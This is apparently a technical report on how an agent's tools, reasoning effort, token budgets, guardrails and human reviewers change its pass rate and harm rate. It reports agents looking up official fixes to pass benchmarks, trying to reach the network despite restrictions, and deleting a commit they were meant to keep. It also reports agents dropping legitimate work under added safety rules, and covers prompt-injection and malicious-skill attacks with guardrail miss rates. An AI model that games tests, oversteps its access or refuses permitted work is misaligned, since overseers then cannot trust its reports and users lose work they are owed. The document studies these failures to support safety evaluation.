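Fan et al. and Yang et al. changed how agents did their work, but every version could run shell commands, so agents without the file editor could still edit the same files. The record from before these changes therefore covers agents that could take the same actions, but its frequencies may no longer be accurate.

Changing how tools are presented to an agent can make an existing kind of harm more common. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the dedicated editor refused to overwrite a file that the agent had not read, but the shell-only version had no such check. The agent could overwrite files in both versions, but it could more easily do so by mistake in the shell-only one.

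You can't tell from earlier runs how often an agent will cause harm with a tool that gives it a new ability. Suppose the team with 200 runs of its coding agent adds a tool that sends email. Those runs contain no harmful emails only because the agent couldn't send any, so they set no upper limit on the rate of such harm. If the agent had been able to send email in all 200 runs, and those runs were independent and free of such harm, the team could put a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the rate, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

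The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that adding MCP tools improved accuracy for most models. But the agents could probably already perform many of the same actions with a mouse and keyboard. By contrast, a single shell can give an agent very broad powers if the agent also has the right passwords.

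Switching from MCP to the command line can widen those powers even if the pass rate stays the same. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an MCP server can keep a password hidden from the model, but a command-line agent can often read it from its environment. The agent can then make any request the password allows, including ones no tool description mentions. In four runs of the earlier trial by Alier Forment and colleagues, the agent bypassed both interfaces and contacted GitHub's web service directly.

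Tests of a new capability also need to check for unwanted changes. ComplexMCP compares the state of the software before and after each run. Its rate of unintended change is *M*ᵦ/*T*, where *M*ᵦ is the number of things the agent changed that should have stayed the same and *T* is the number of changes the task requires. An agent that makes all four required changes but also sends one unwanted message has a rate of 0.25, and the run counts as a failure. This method can't detect harm that leaves the recorded state unchanged, such as reading a private file.

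An agent can also gain new powers without its team deciding to add them. In the published servers that Liu and colleagues examined, the main changes were reworded descriptions and added tools. Comparing the tool lists before and after an update would reveal an added tool, but not wider permissions for an existing one.

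## What happens when reasoning effort or the token budget changes?

Reasoning effort and the token budget can greatly change how much work an agent does with the same tools. Reasoning effort influences how much work the model puts into a request, while the token budget limits how many tokens the agent can use before the harness ends the run.

### Why effort and budget are separate settings

Anthropic says that effort affects all the tokens in a response, including ordinary text and tool calls, so changing it has an effect even when reasoning is off. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also affects how many files the agent reads, how much it checks its work and how far it goes before consulting the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for missing context instead of using tokens to find it.

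Reasoning effort and the token budget are separate settings, so an agent at low effort can use up a large budget through many small steps, while one at high effort can finish well within it. But raising the effort without changing the budget may cause more runs to end at the limit. The cap on a single response matters too, and Anthropic advised users of Claude Opus 4.8 to start with a cap of 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort levels.

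A model's name doesn't specify its reasoning effort or token budget. If a developer doesn't set an effort level, Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use medium and Anthropic's other models use high. A team that moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the level therefore also lowers the effort from high to medium. A vendor can also change its harness's default for the same model, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026.

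A change in reasoning effort may noticeably affect only the cost. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on their 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code that leaves extended reasoning off by default. It passed 34 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the newer release, and each attempt cost 44% as much.

How much work one model does at "high" effort doesn't indicate how much another will do at the same setting, because developers implement effort levels differently. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that Qwen3 enforces its reasoning limits by interrupting the model, while Kimi K3's developers trained it with penalties for exceeding a token budget.

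### How much a larger budget helps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect of the total token budget. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and reused AISI's earlier data on cyber tasks. In the main experiment, they kept reasoning effort high, allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, and set total budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The harness summarised long conversations and let the agent repeatedly submit new answers.

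AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when agents had more than 10 million tokens, with some taking up to 50 million. It also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but the summary doesn't specify whether that gain is relative or in percentage points.

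McFadyen and colleagues also compared their results with what the models had achieved by the usual limit in published evaluations. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the increase in budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Tested limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
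| SWE-bench Pro (code repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. All six models were still improving there at 10 million tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, most unsuccessful attempts ended when the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would not have changed the outcome. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only twelve problems.

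These scores are also higher than an ordinary pass rate would be, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs the agent learned whether each submission was right. Repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark, and a customer who receives only one answer would not get that benefit.

Newer models gained more from large budgets. They solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks and solved those tasks more consistently on five. AISI estimated time horizons on cyber tasks at 80% success rather than METR's 50%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. A budget that was ample for an old model may therefore be too small for a newer one.

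A budget cut affects long tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A simulated corporate network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team might see no change in short repairs like the one in `auth.ts` after a cut that stops most of its agent's longer jobs.

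A low token cap can still help compare models. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its cyber time horizons because success rates without it are too high for the calculation to work. The resulting figures understate what the models could do with more tokens.

### Pass rate and cost by effort level

Sun and colleagues varied only the effort setting for each of eight models. The table shows pass rates for six of them on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one run per task. The highest level is "xhigh" for the GPT models and "max" for the others. A dash marks an untested level.

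| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | – | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | – | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

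More effort clearly helped GPT-5.6 Luna, whose pass rate rose by 21 points between low and xhigh. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. This 15% flip rate is close to the 13% that Liu and Han found between reruns on their hard tasks. In a separate check with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance.

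Some of the benefit of high effort came from looking up answers. In the original SWE-bench Pro environment, agents could find the official fix in the repository's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its pass rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model scored 59.1% at both effort levels.

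In the corrected environment, Kimi K3's code-repair score still rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at max, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from 54.5% to 72.7%. These gains are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks and one run at each level. A team should also check that a higher-effort agent isn't finding answers that would be unavailable in real work.

Higher reasoning effort costs more even when the task doesn't need it. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, an attempt cost 2.5 times as much at xhigh effort as at low. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, a 2026 study of software rebuilding, Claude Opus 5 got full marks on one task at all five effort levels, while the cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79. That task was too easy to show whether more effort could improve quality.

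Turning reasoning off can raise costs, because the agent may take more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with no reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, Claude Sonnet 5 could also use more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at medium (9,741).

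Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check rejects the result. Compared with always using xhigh, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%. As with other retries, part of the gain comes from the second attempt, and the method depends on a reliable checker.

### Reasoning switched off in three harnesses

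In Liu and Han's tests on their 45 hard tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did worse without reasoning only in mini-SWE-agent. They switched reasoning off on the server that ran the model, so the change was identical for every harness, and they ran each version twice. The change in points is the difference between the results on the same tasks with and without reasoning.

| Harness | Passed with reasoning | Passed without | Change in points | Median steps, with and without |
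|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 28 of 90 | 18 of 90 | −11.1 | 106.5, 98 |
| Claude Code | 21 of 90 | 22 of 87 | +2.2 | 103.5, 126 |
| OpenCode | 15 of 88 | 16 of 86 | +3.4 | 56, 78.5 |

Of the three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent had the highest pass rate with reasoning on, but Claude Code had the highest with reasoning off. This may be because the model made up for the missing reasoning by taking more steps in Claude Code and OpenCode, but took fewer steps in mini-SWE-agent.

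The evidence for this interaction is only suggestive. The loss in mini-SWE-agent was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.04), but would not be after correcting for the three harnesses tested. The two small gains could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.77 for each). A different model, HY4-Preview, lost 11.1 points in Claude Code when Liu and Han turned off its reasoning, but with one run per version, that could also be chance (*p* = 0.27).

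The contrast was much larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter harness, where scores were already near 100%. Testing an effort setting in one harness therefore gives only weak evidence about its effect in another.

### Harm, refusals and variation between attempts

The experiments above measured success, cost and some behaviour, but not how often agents broke a stated safety rule at each effort level, so they can't show whether more effort raises or lowers the harm rate. Either is plausible, since a higher-effort agent checks its work more but also takes more actions and goes further before it consults the user.

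Higher reasoning effort could lead to harm in more runs simply because the agent takes more actions. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a harmful action, the share of runs with harm would rise from about 1.5% to 2.8%. The real chance per call may change with effort, so this calculation shows only why a team should measure harm again when it changes the effort level.

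Some of the behaviour seen at higher effort is concerning. After Sun and colleagues restricted network access, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. The restrictions blocked these attempts, but a written instruction alone might not have. In another task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a repository's history and removed a commit it was supposed to preserve, while its lower-effort run passed. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

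A larger token budget can also make an agent more capable of doing harm. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on simulated attacks improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If an agent fails to complete an attack in a test, that result therefore applies only up to the budget tested.

Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. Sun and colleagues scored a provider's refusal as a wrong answer on a set of science questions, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether refusals changed with effort. The effect of effort on variation between attempts is also unclear, because their main agent experiments used one run per task. Measuring it would take repeated runs at each effort level. *ScrambleToolBench* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 failed in different ways at low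 effort, differing in how often they quit and how often they reached the limit of 100 actions.

### What the record should state

An operating record should give the actual effort level rather than "default", along with the cap on each response and the total budget. Published evaluations often omit the budget. McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 sources they reviewed. The record should also include how many answers the agent could submit and whether it received feedback, since both affected the AISI scores.

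A curve of success against tokens is more useful than one pass rate. To draw it, a team logs the number of tokens the agent had used when it solved each task. For *N* runs, the success rate at a budget of *t* tokens is:

*S*(*t*) = (number of runs solved within *t* tokens) / *N*

Suppose the team with 190 successes in 200 runs finds that 170 of the successes used at most 1 million tokens, 184 at most 2 million, and all 190 at most 5 million. On its curve, the pass rate is 85% at 1 million tokens, 92% at 2 million and 95% at 5 million. The team can estimate, without running anything again, that cutting the budget from 5 million to 2 million would lower the pass rate by 3 percentage points. This assumes that the agent works the same way until it reaches the limit, which may be false if the harness shows the model how many tokens remain.

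The old runs are less informative about a larger budget. Under the same assumption, the 190 successes would remain successes, and only failed runs that had reached the limit could turn into successes. But those runs would also last longer, and the record contains no evidence about what harm the agent might do in the extra steps. A change in effort can alter every run from its first step, so the team needs a new curve for each effort level it plans to use.

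## How do guardrails change completed work and harm?

Unlike a token budget, which ends a run whatever the agent is doing, a guardrail intervenes only when it classifies something as a violation, so its effect depends on how well it separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Guardrails that rely on judgment also produce false blocks, which stop harmless actions that the task requires. Adding or replacing a guardrail may therefore change the harm rate, the pass rate or both.

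### Where a guardrail acts and what follows an alarm

A guardrail can check the input, the agent's plan, each tool call or the final output. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel and refund a flight she has already taken, which the airline's rules forbid. An input filter could reject the request before the model starts work, and a plan check could reject the agent's list of intended steps. A tool-call check could use the booking number and the flight's status to stop the cancellation. An output check would examine only the closing message, and the agent might already have issued the refund by then.

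The best position for a guardrail can depend on the model. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared a guardrail that checked the model's text with one that checked each proposed tool call. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unsafe tool calls was 2.4% with the text check and 6.8% with the tool-call check. With the other three models, the tool-call check had the lower rate. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in its text, it usually doesn't call the tool either. A team that changes its model may therefore need to retest where it places its guardrail.

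When a guardrail flags an action, the harness can abort the run, block the action and let the agent continue, or block it and explain why. Some guardrails can also rewrite the action or pass the decision to a person.

A guardrail can work much better when it tells the agent why it flagged an action. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen2.5-14B agent against prompt injection, in which text in a web page, email or tool result instructs the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. When the guardrail returned its analysis of what was wrong along with a safety rating, rather than the rating alone, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 26.0% to 7.0%, and the share of user tasks completed rose from 52.5% to 58.1%. The same model judged the actions in both versions, so shortening the message sent after an alarm could raise the harm rate even if the detector is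 unchanged.

### How false blocks add up

A false-block rate that looks negligible for one call can affect a large share of long runs. If each harmless call has an independent chance *q* of a false block, the chance of at least one in a run of *n* calls is:

P(at least one false block) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.5% and 100 calls, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

| False-block rate per call | Runs of 10 calls with a false block | Runs of 100 calls with a false block |
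|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

A benchmark of short tasks can therefore make a guardrail look almost free when it would interrupt most of a company's longer jobs.

How much these false blocks reduce completed work depends on what happens after each one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of its 100-call runs without a guardrail. If a guardrail falsely blocks 0.5% of calls and each block ends the run, the pass rate falls to 95% × 0.606 ≈ 58%. If the agent finds another way to do the work after 90% of false blocks, 0.05% of calls end in an unrecovered block, and the pass rate is 95% × 0.951 ≈ 90%. Each recovery takes extra steps, so the cost per solved task may rise even when the pass rate barely changes.

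False blocks may also cluster in certain kinds of task. If a guardrail misclassifies ordinary security maintenance as an attack, it may block every security maintenance run several times and never interrupt anything else. Fewer runs would then contain a false block than the formula predicts, but a team that does mostly security maintenance could find the agent nearly useless. The team would not learn this from a false-block rate measured on someone else's tasks.

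### Detection varies with the kind of harm

Many guardrail models give each action a risk score *s* and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold θ. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines the two error rates:

α(θ) = P(*s* ≥ θ | the action is harmless)

β(θ) = P(*s* < θ | the action is a violation)

A guardrail's false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of violations it lets through. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that for a fixed stream of proposed actions, the information available to the guardrail sets the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate. Combining several checks can't beat this limit if they all use the same information. More information, such as the history of the run, may reduce both kinds of error.

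In a real run, an agent may propose different actions after a guardrail blocks one, so logs from unguarded runs may not predict how the guardrail would affect completed work and harm.

Error rates also depend on the kind of violation. Mou and colleagues tested several guardrail models on logged tool calls from three agent-safety benchmarks. AgentHarm covers harmful user requests, while ASB and AgentDojo cover prompt injection. The first percentage in each cell of the table is the share of unsafe calls the guardrail caught. The second is the share of safe calls it flagged, calculated from the reported accuracy and the number of safe and unsafe calls.

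| Guardrail model | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81%, 18% | 15%, 8% | 22%, 4% |
| Safiron | 32%, 17% | 33%, 31% | 56%, 23% |
| ShieldAgent | 96%, 91% | 52%, 37% | 97%, 54% |
| TS-Guard | 97%, 46% | 94%, 4% | 89%, 7% |

Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the unsafe calls in AgentHarm but only 15% in ASB and 22% in AgentDojo. Its developers trained it to classify prompts and responses, and a call that carries out a planted instruction can look like ordinary work out of context. A team that knew only the AgentHarm result would badly overestimate how well Llama Guard 3 protects against prompt injection.

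TS-Guard did best overall, but Mou and colleagues built it themselves and trained it partly on other sections of ASB. It also flagged nearly half of the safe calls in AgentHarm. All three sets come from safety tests, so flag rates in ordinary work could be quite different.

Because detectors differ so much, replacing one can change harm while the amount of completed work stays nearly the same. Mou and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent feedback from one of two detectors, TS-Guard or Safiron, on ASB tasks with prompt injection. With TS-Guard, the agent completed 49.0% of its users' tasks and 6.2% of attacks succeeded. With Safiron, it completed 47.5% and 65.5% of attacks succeeded.

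On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases with TS-Guard and 1.4% with ShieldAgent, but the agent completed 42.8% of its users' tasks with TS-Guard and only 24.9% with ShieldAgent. False alarms probably explain much of this gap, since ShieldAgent flagged 54% of the safe calls in the AgentDojo logs and TS-Guard flagged 7%.

### Aborting a run or giving feedback

Mou and colleagues also compared feedback with aborting on AgentDojo, using TS-Guard to check the agent's actions in both versions. The version that aborted used the LlamaFirewall framework, which also has an input filter, so the two versions differed in more than their response to an alarm.

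| Agent | Response | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | Abort | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | Feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guardrail | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Abort | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Aborting reduced completed work by about six points with each agent. Compared with having no guardrail, feedback raised GPT-4o's completed work by 16 points and left Qwen's about the same. One likely reason for the difference is that attacks succeeded three times as often against the unguarded GPT-4o agent as against the unguarded Qwen agent. Stopping an attack can return an agent to its user's task, so an agent that is often diverted has more to gain. This benefit disappears when there is no attack, so a team shouldn't expect the same gain in everyday work.

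Letting a run continue after a violation gives the agent more chances to cause harm, but in these tests harm rose by less than one point with either agent. Verma and colleagues also checked 31 cases in which the agent revised its plan after feedback, and found none in which it switched to a different unsafe tool call. With so few cases, the true rate could still be several percent.

### Rules that software can check exactly

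Software can enforce some rules without judgment. Ray's example is a daily limit on transfers to one recipient, which it can check by adding up the amounts. A ban on emailing personal data to people outside an approved list is harder to enforce, because a fallible classifier has to decide what counts as personal data.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They had used language models to generate the medical-records policy. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), and most of these needed only a simple check. For instance, the software can confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, but it can't enforce a rule against inventing information in the same way.

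Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without these checks, keeping the full policy in the prompt in both versions. Without the checks, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 52% of ordinary runs, depending on the model, the tools and the benchmark. The rate reached 78% in one test where simulated users tried to make the agent break the rules.

| Agent | Tasks | Runs with a violation, without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
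|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, no run violated these rules, because the software is designed to reject every call that breaks one. This guarantee doesn't cover rules the software can't check. Measured success did not fall. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants but not for the airline agents. With only 50 tasks, the airline test could have missed a modest loss.

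Hong and colleagues looked through the runs for an explanation. A blocked agent received an error message naming the rule and often used it to find a permitted way to finish. Without the check, the agent could carry out the forbidden action and end with the wrong result. A guardrail can therefore turn a failure into a success when breaking the rule would also spoil the task.

Adding such a check can also change the tool interface. Six of the 16 airline tools needed an extra parameter, such as the customer's ID, so the software could verify the request. The measured change in success therefore combines the effect of blocking with the effect of the new tool definitions.

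### Harm without an attacker

An agent can damage a user's files or settings even when the request is innocent and nobody is attacking. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests this with 45 computer-use tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to clear YouTube entries from the browser history, which also contains entries from other sites. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or, more easily, delete everything. Both satisfy the request, but only the first counts as safe.

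The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each proposed action. When an action was blocked, the agent received an explanation and could revise its proposal up to twice before the harness ended the run.

| | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 of 45 (62.2%) | 28 of 45 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 of 45 (37.8%) | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
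| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |

Only three tasks ended differently with the guardrail. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had previously succeeded. Liu and Han typically saw about six outcomes change between identical runs on 45 hard coding tasks, so chance could easily explain all three differences.

The same guardrail did much better on single actions, correctly classifying 79.9% of 324 logged actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. But its accuracy was about 50% on the 58 actions taken from these modified tasks, where labelling every action "allowed" would have scored 53%. A guardrail can therefore have a high average on a mixed set of actions but be poor at detecting the mistakes a team wants to prevent.

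Verma and colleagues ran a larger test and found a clearer reduction in harm. They ran 400 scenarios involving payments, health data, email, files and system administration with each of four models, or 1,600 runs per version. The share of unsafe executions fell from 10.6% without a guardrail to 7.1% when one checked tool calls and the agent could revise its plan. Reported task completion was 70.2% without the guardrail and 71.3% with it.

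RAIL Guard's developers ran this test themselves, and their paper reports completion inconsistently, with one figure caption giving 34% to 38%. Even if the higher figures are right, the test can't rule out a loss of a few points. The safety improvement also varied by model. The unsafe rate fell from 9.6% to 4.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 16.8% to 14.0% with GPT-5.3. System administration remained risky, with unsafe executions falling from 21.5% to 16.5%.

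### When protection costs work

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, instead gave the agent extra instructions. They derived 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents misbehaving, such as a rule against weakening a test to make it pass. The harness loads the relevant rules into the prompt, but nothing outside the model blocks an action, so AgentGuard is not strictly a guardrail. Its results still show how caution can also affect legitimate work.

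One study tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 multi-step tasks, running each task three times with guardrail rules and three times without them. Every task included one step designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The rules reduced abnormal behaviour from 69.0% of runs to 26.7%. Full success, which meant handling the bad step correctly and completing the remaining work, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

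Human reviewers also judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented misbehaviour without losing legitimate work | 100 |
| Prevented misbehaviour but lost legitimate work | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Only lost legitimate work | 25 |
| Caused misbehaviour | 6 |
| Caused misbehaviour and lost legitimate work | 1 |

In total, there were 129 safety gains and 32 purely adverse effects. The agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them. Often it rightly refused the bad step but then dropped the rest of the job. The share of runs in which it completed all the legitimate work fell from 49% without the rules to 42% with them, but the 95% interval for this change runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3. Reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules, which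 may have influenced their judgments.

A guardrail can also reduce completed work more in one harness than in another. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a permission system for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Each skill declares the permissions it needs, and the guardrail blocks actions outside them. The test used 50 skills, each with a harmless version and versions containing malicious instructions. The table shows results for malicious instructions written to blend in with the skill.

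| Harness and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78%, 54% | 39 of 42, 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24%, 6% | 40 of 41, 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4%, 2% | 29 of 41, 29 of 41 |

With SkillGuard, task success fell from 97.6% to 78.0% in Codex CLI and didn't change in the other two harnesses. Each harness ran a different model, so the loss could come from the harness, the model or how the two work together. SkillGuard also translates each harness's tools into its own list of permissions, and an error there could block legitimate work. A team that had tested SkillGuard only in Claude Code would not have expected to lose a fifth of its completed tasks in Codex CLI.

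Claude Code's low attack rate may overstate how well it resists attacks. Pan and colleagues note that some attacks failed because the agent couldn't finish complex tasks. A more capable model might complete more of both the user's work and the attacker's, so a weak agent's low harm rate may not last after an upgrade.

### Why the studies disagree about cost

The table gives the main results. The levels of harm are not comparable between studies because harm means successful attacks for Mou and Pan, unsafe completions for Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, unsafe tool executions for Verma, rule violations for Hong, and abnormal behaviour for Dai and Wang.

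| Study | Response to a violation | Harm, without and with protection | Completed work, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Abort | 56.2%, 1.0% | 26.9%, 20.8% |
| Same | Feedback | 56.2%, 1.2% | 26.9%, 42.8% |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Feedback, then stop | 37.8%, 33.3% | 62.2%, 62.2% |
| Verma and colleagues | Feedback | 10.6%, 7.1% | 70.2%, 71.3% |
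| Hong and colleagues, in-car assistant | Error message | 21%, 0% | 59%, 72% |
| Dai and Wang | Instructions only | 69.0%, 26.7% | 49%, 42% |
| Pan and colleagues, Codex CLI | Block | 24%, 6% | 97.6%, 78.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how often attacks or rule violations were already ruining the unguarded agent's tasks. If they ruin many, a guardrail can raise the pass rate by preventing them. On harmless tasks that the agent would have completed anyway, a guardrail adds little and can lose work by blocking legitimate actions. A test built around attacks therefore makes a guardrail's effect on completed work look better than it would be at a company whose agents are rarely attacked.

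A guardrail's measured effect also depends on what counts as completed work. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test, the unguarded agent achieved the stated goal in all 45 tasks, but did so unsafely in 17. An ordinary pass rate would have fallen from 100% without the guardrail to 95.6% with it. The researchers counted only safe completions, and on that basis the guardrail did not reduce completed work.

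False alarms and task length explain part of the remaining difference. An exact ownership check should block few legitimate cancellations, while a model that flags half of all safe calls will disrupt most runs. Verma and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 2% and no loss of completed work, but the same rate on every call would interrupt 87% of 100-call runs.

These studies don't show how much guardrails in general reduce completed work. To estimate the reduction for its own agent, a team needs to run harmless tasks of the usual length with the guardrail and response it plans to use. To measure how well the guardrail prevents violations, it needs a separate set of tasks that tempt or pressure the agent into them. A single average over both sets would depend on how many tasks of each kind the team included.

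### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Evaluators sometimes switch off safety classifiers to find out what a model can do without them. This helps them judge what might happen if the safeguards failed, but the configuration they test differs from the one people use.

A simple correction can't convert an agent's harm rate with the guardrail off into its rate with the guardrail on. Llama Guard 3's detection rate was 81% on AgentHarm and 15% on ASB. If an agent carries out a harmful action in 10% of runs without a guardrail, catching 81% of those actions would reduce the rate to 1.9%, while catching 15% would reduce it to 8.5%. The same guardrail could therefore produce either result, depending on the kind of harm. The calculation also assumes that each run has at most one harmful action and that the agent doesn't try again after a block.

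The pass rate with the guardrail off can also overstate or understate how much work the deployed agent will complete. False blocks, which accumulate over long runs, can reduce the work it completes, while feedback from the guardrail may help it complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. A tester could run both on the same harmless tasks, in the same harness and at the same reasoning effort. If the difference in completed work were larger than the variation between reruns of the same system, it would estimate how much work is lost to the stricter safeguards. Counting refusals separately would show how much of that loss came from over-refusal, meaning the refusal of legitimate requests. A second set of tasks with stated safety rules would show how much harm the stricter safeguards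 prevented. Without such a comparison, a pass rate or harm rate for one shouldn't go into the other's operating record, even though the model is the same.

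## Is the person who approves actions part of what was measured?

An approval gate lets a person block an agent's actions, as a guardrail does in software. If the person refuses a harmful action, it doesn't happen, so the harm rate doesn't include it. Results gathered under supervision therefore reflect the agent and its reviewer together.

Suppose an agent proposes one harmful action in 2% of its runs. The harm rate then depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of harmful proposals the reviewer stops. With a proposal rate *p* and a catch rate *c*:

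harm rate = *p*(1 − *c*)

| Reviewer | Harmful proposals in 1,000 runs | Stopped | Carried out | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Stops half | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.0% |
| No reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |

The agent is the same in every row, yet removing the most careful reviewer would multiply the harm rate by five. The harm rate alone can't show how much of the safety came from the agent. A rate of 0.4% could also come from pairing an agent that proposes harmful actions in 4% of runs with a reviewer who blocks 90% of them.

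The team in the first section let its agent work overnight on the strength of 200 runs without harm. That record puts a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the agent's rate of harmful actions only if nobody was filtering them. If a reviewer had been stopping 80% of harmful proposals, the limit on the agent's own rate would be about 7.4%, which is the limit that applies overnight, when nobody is reviewing.

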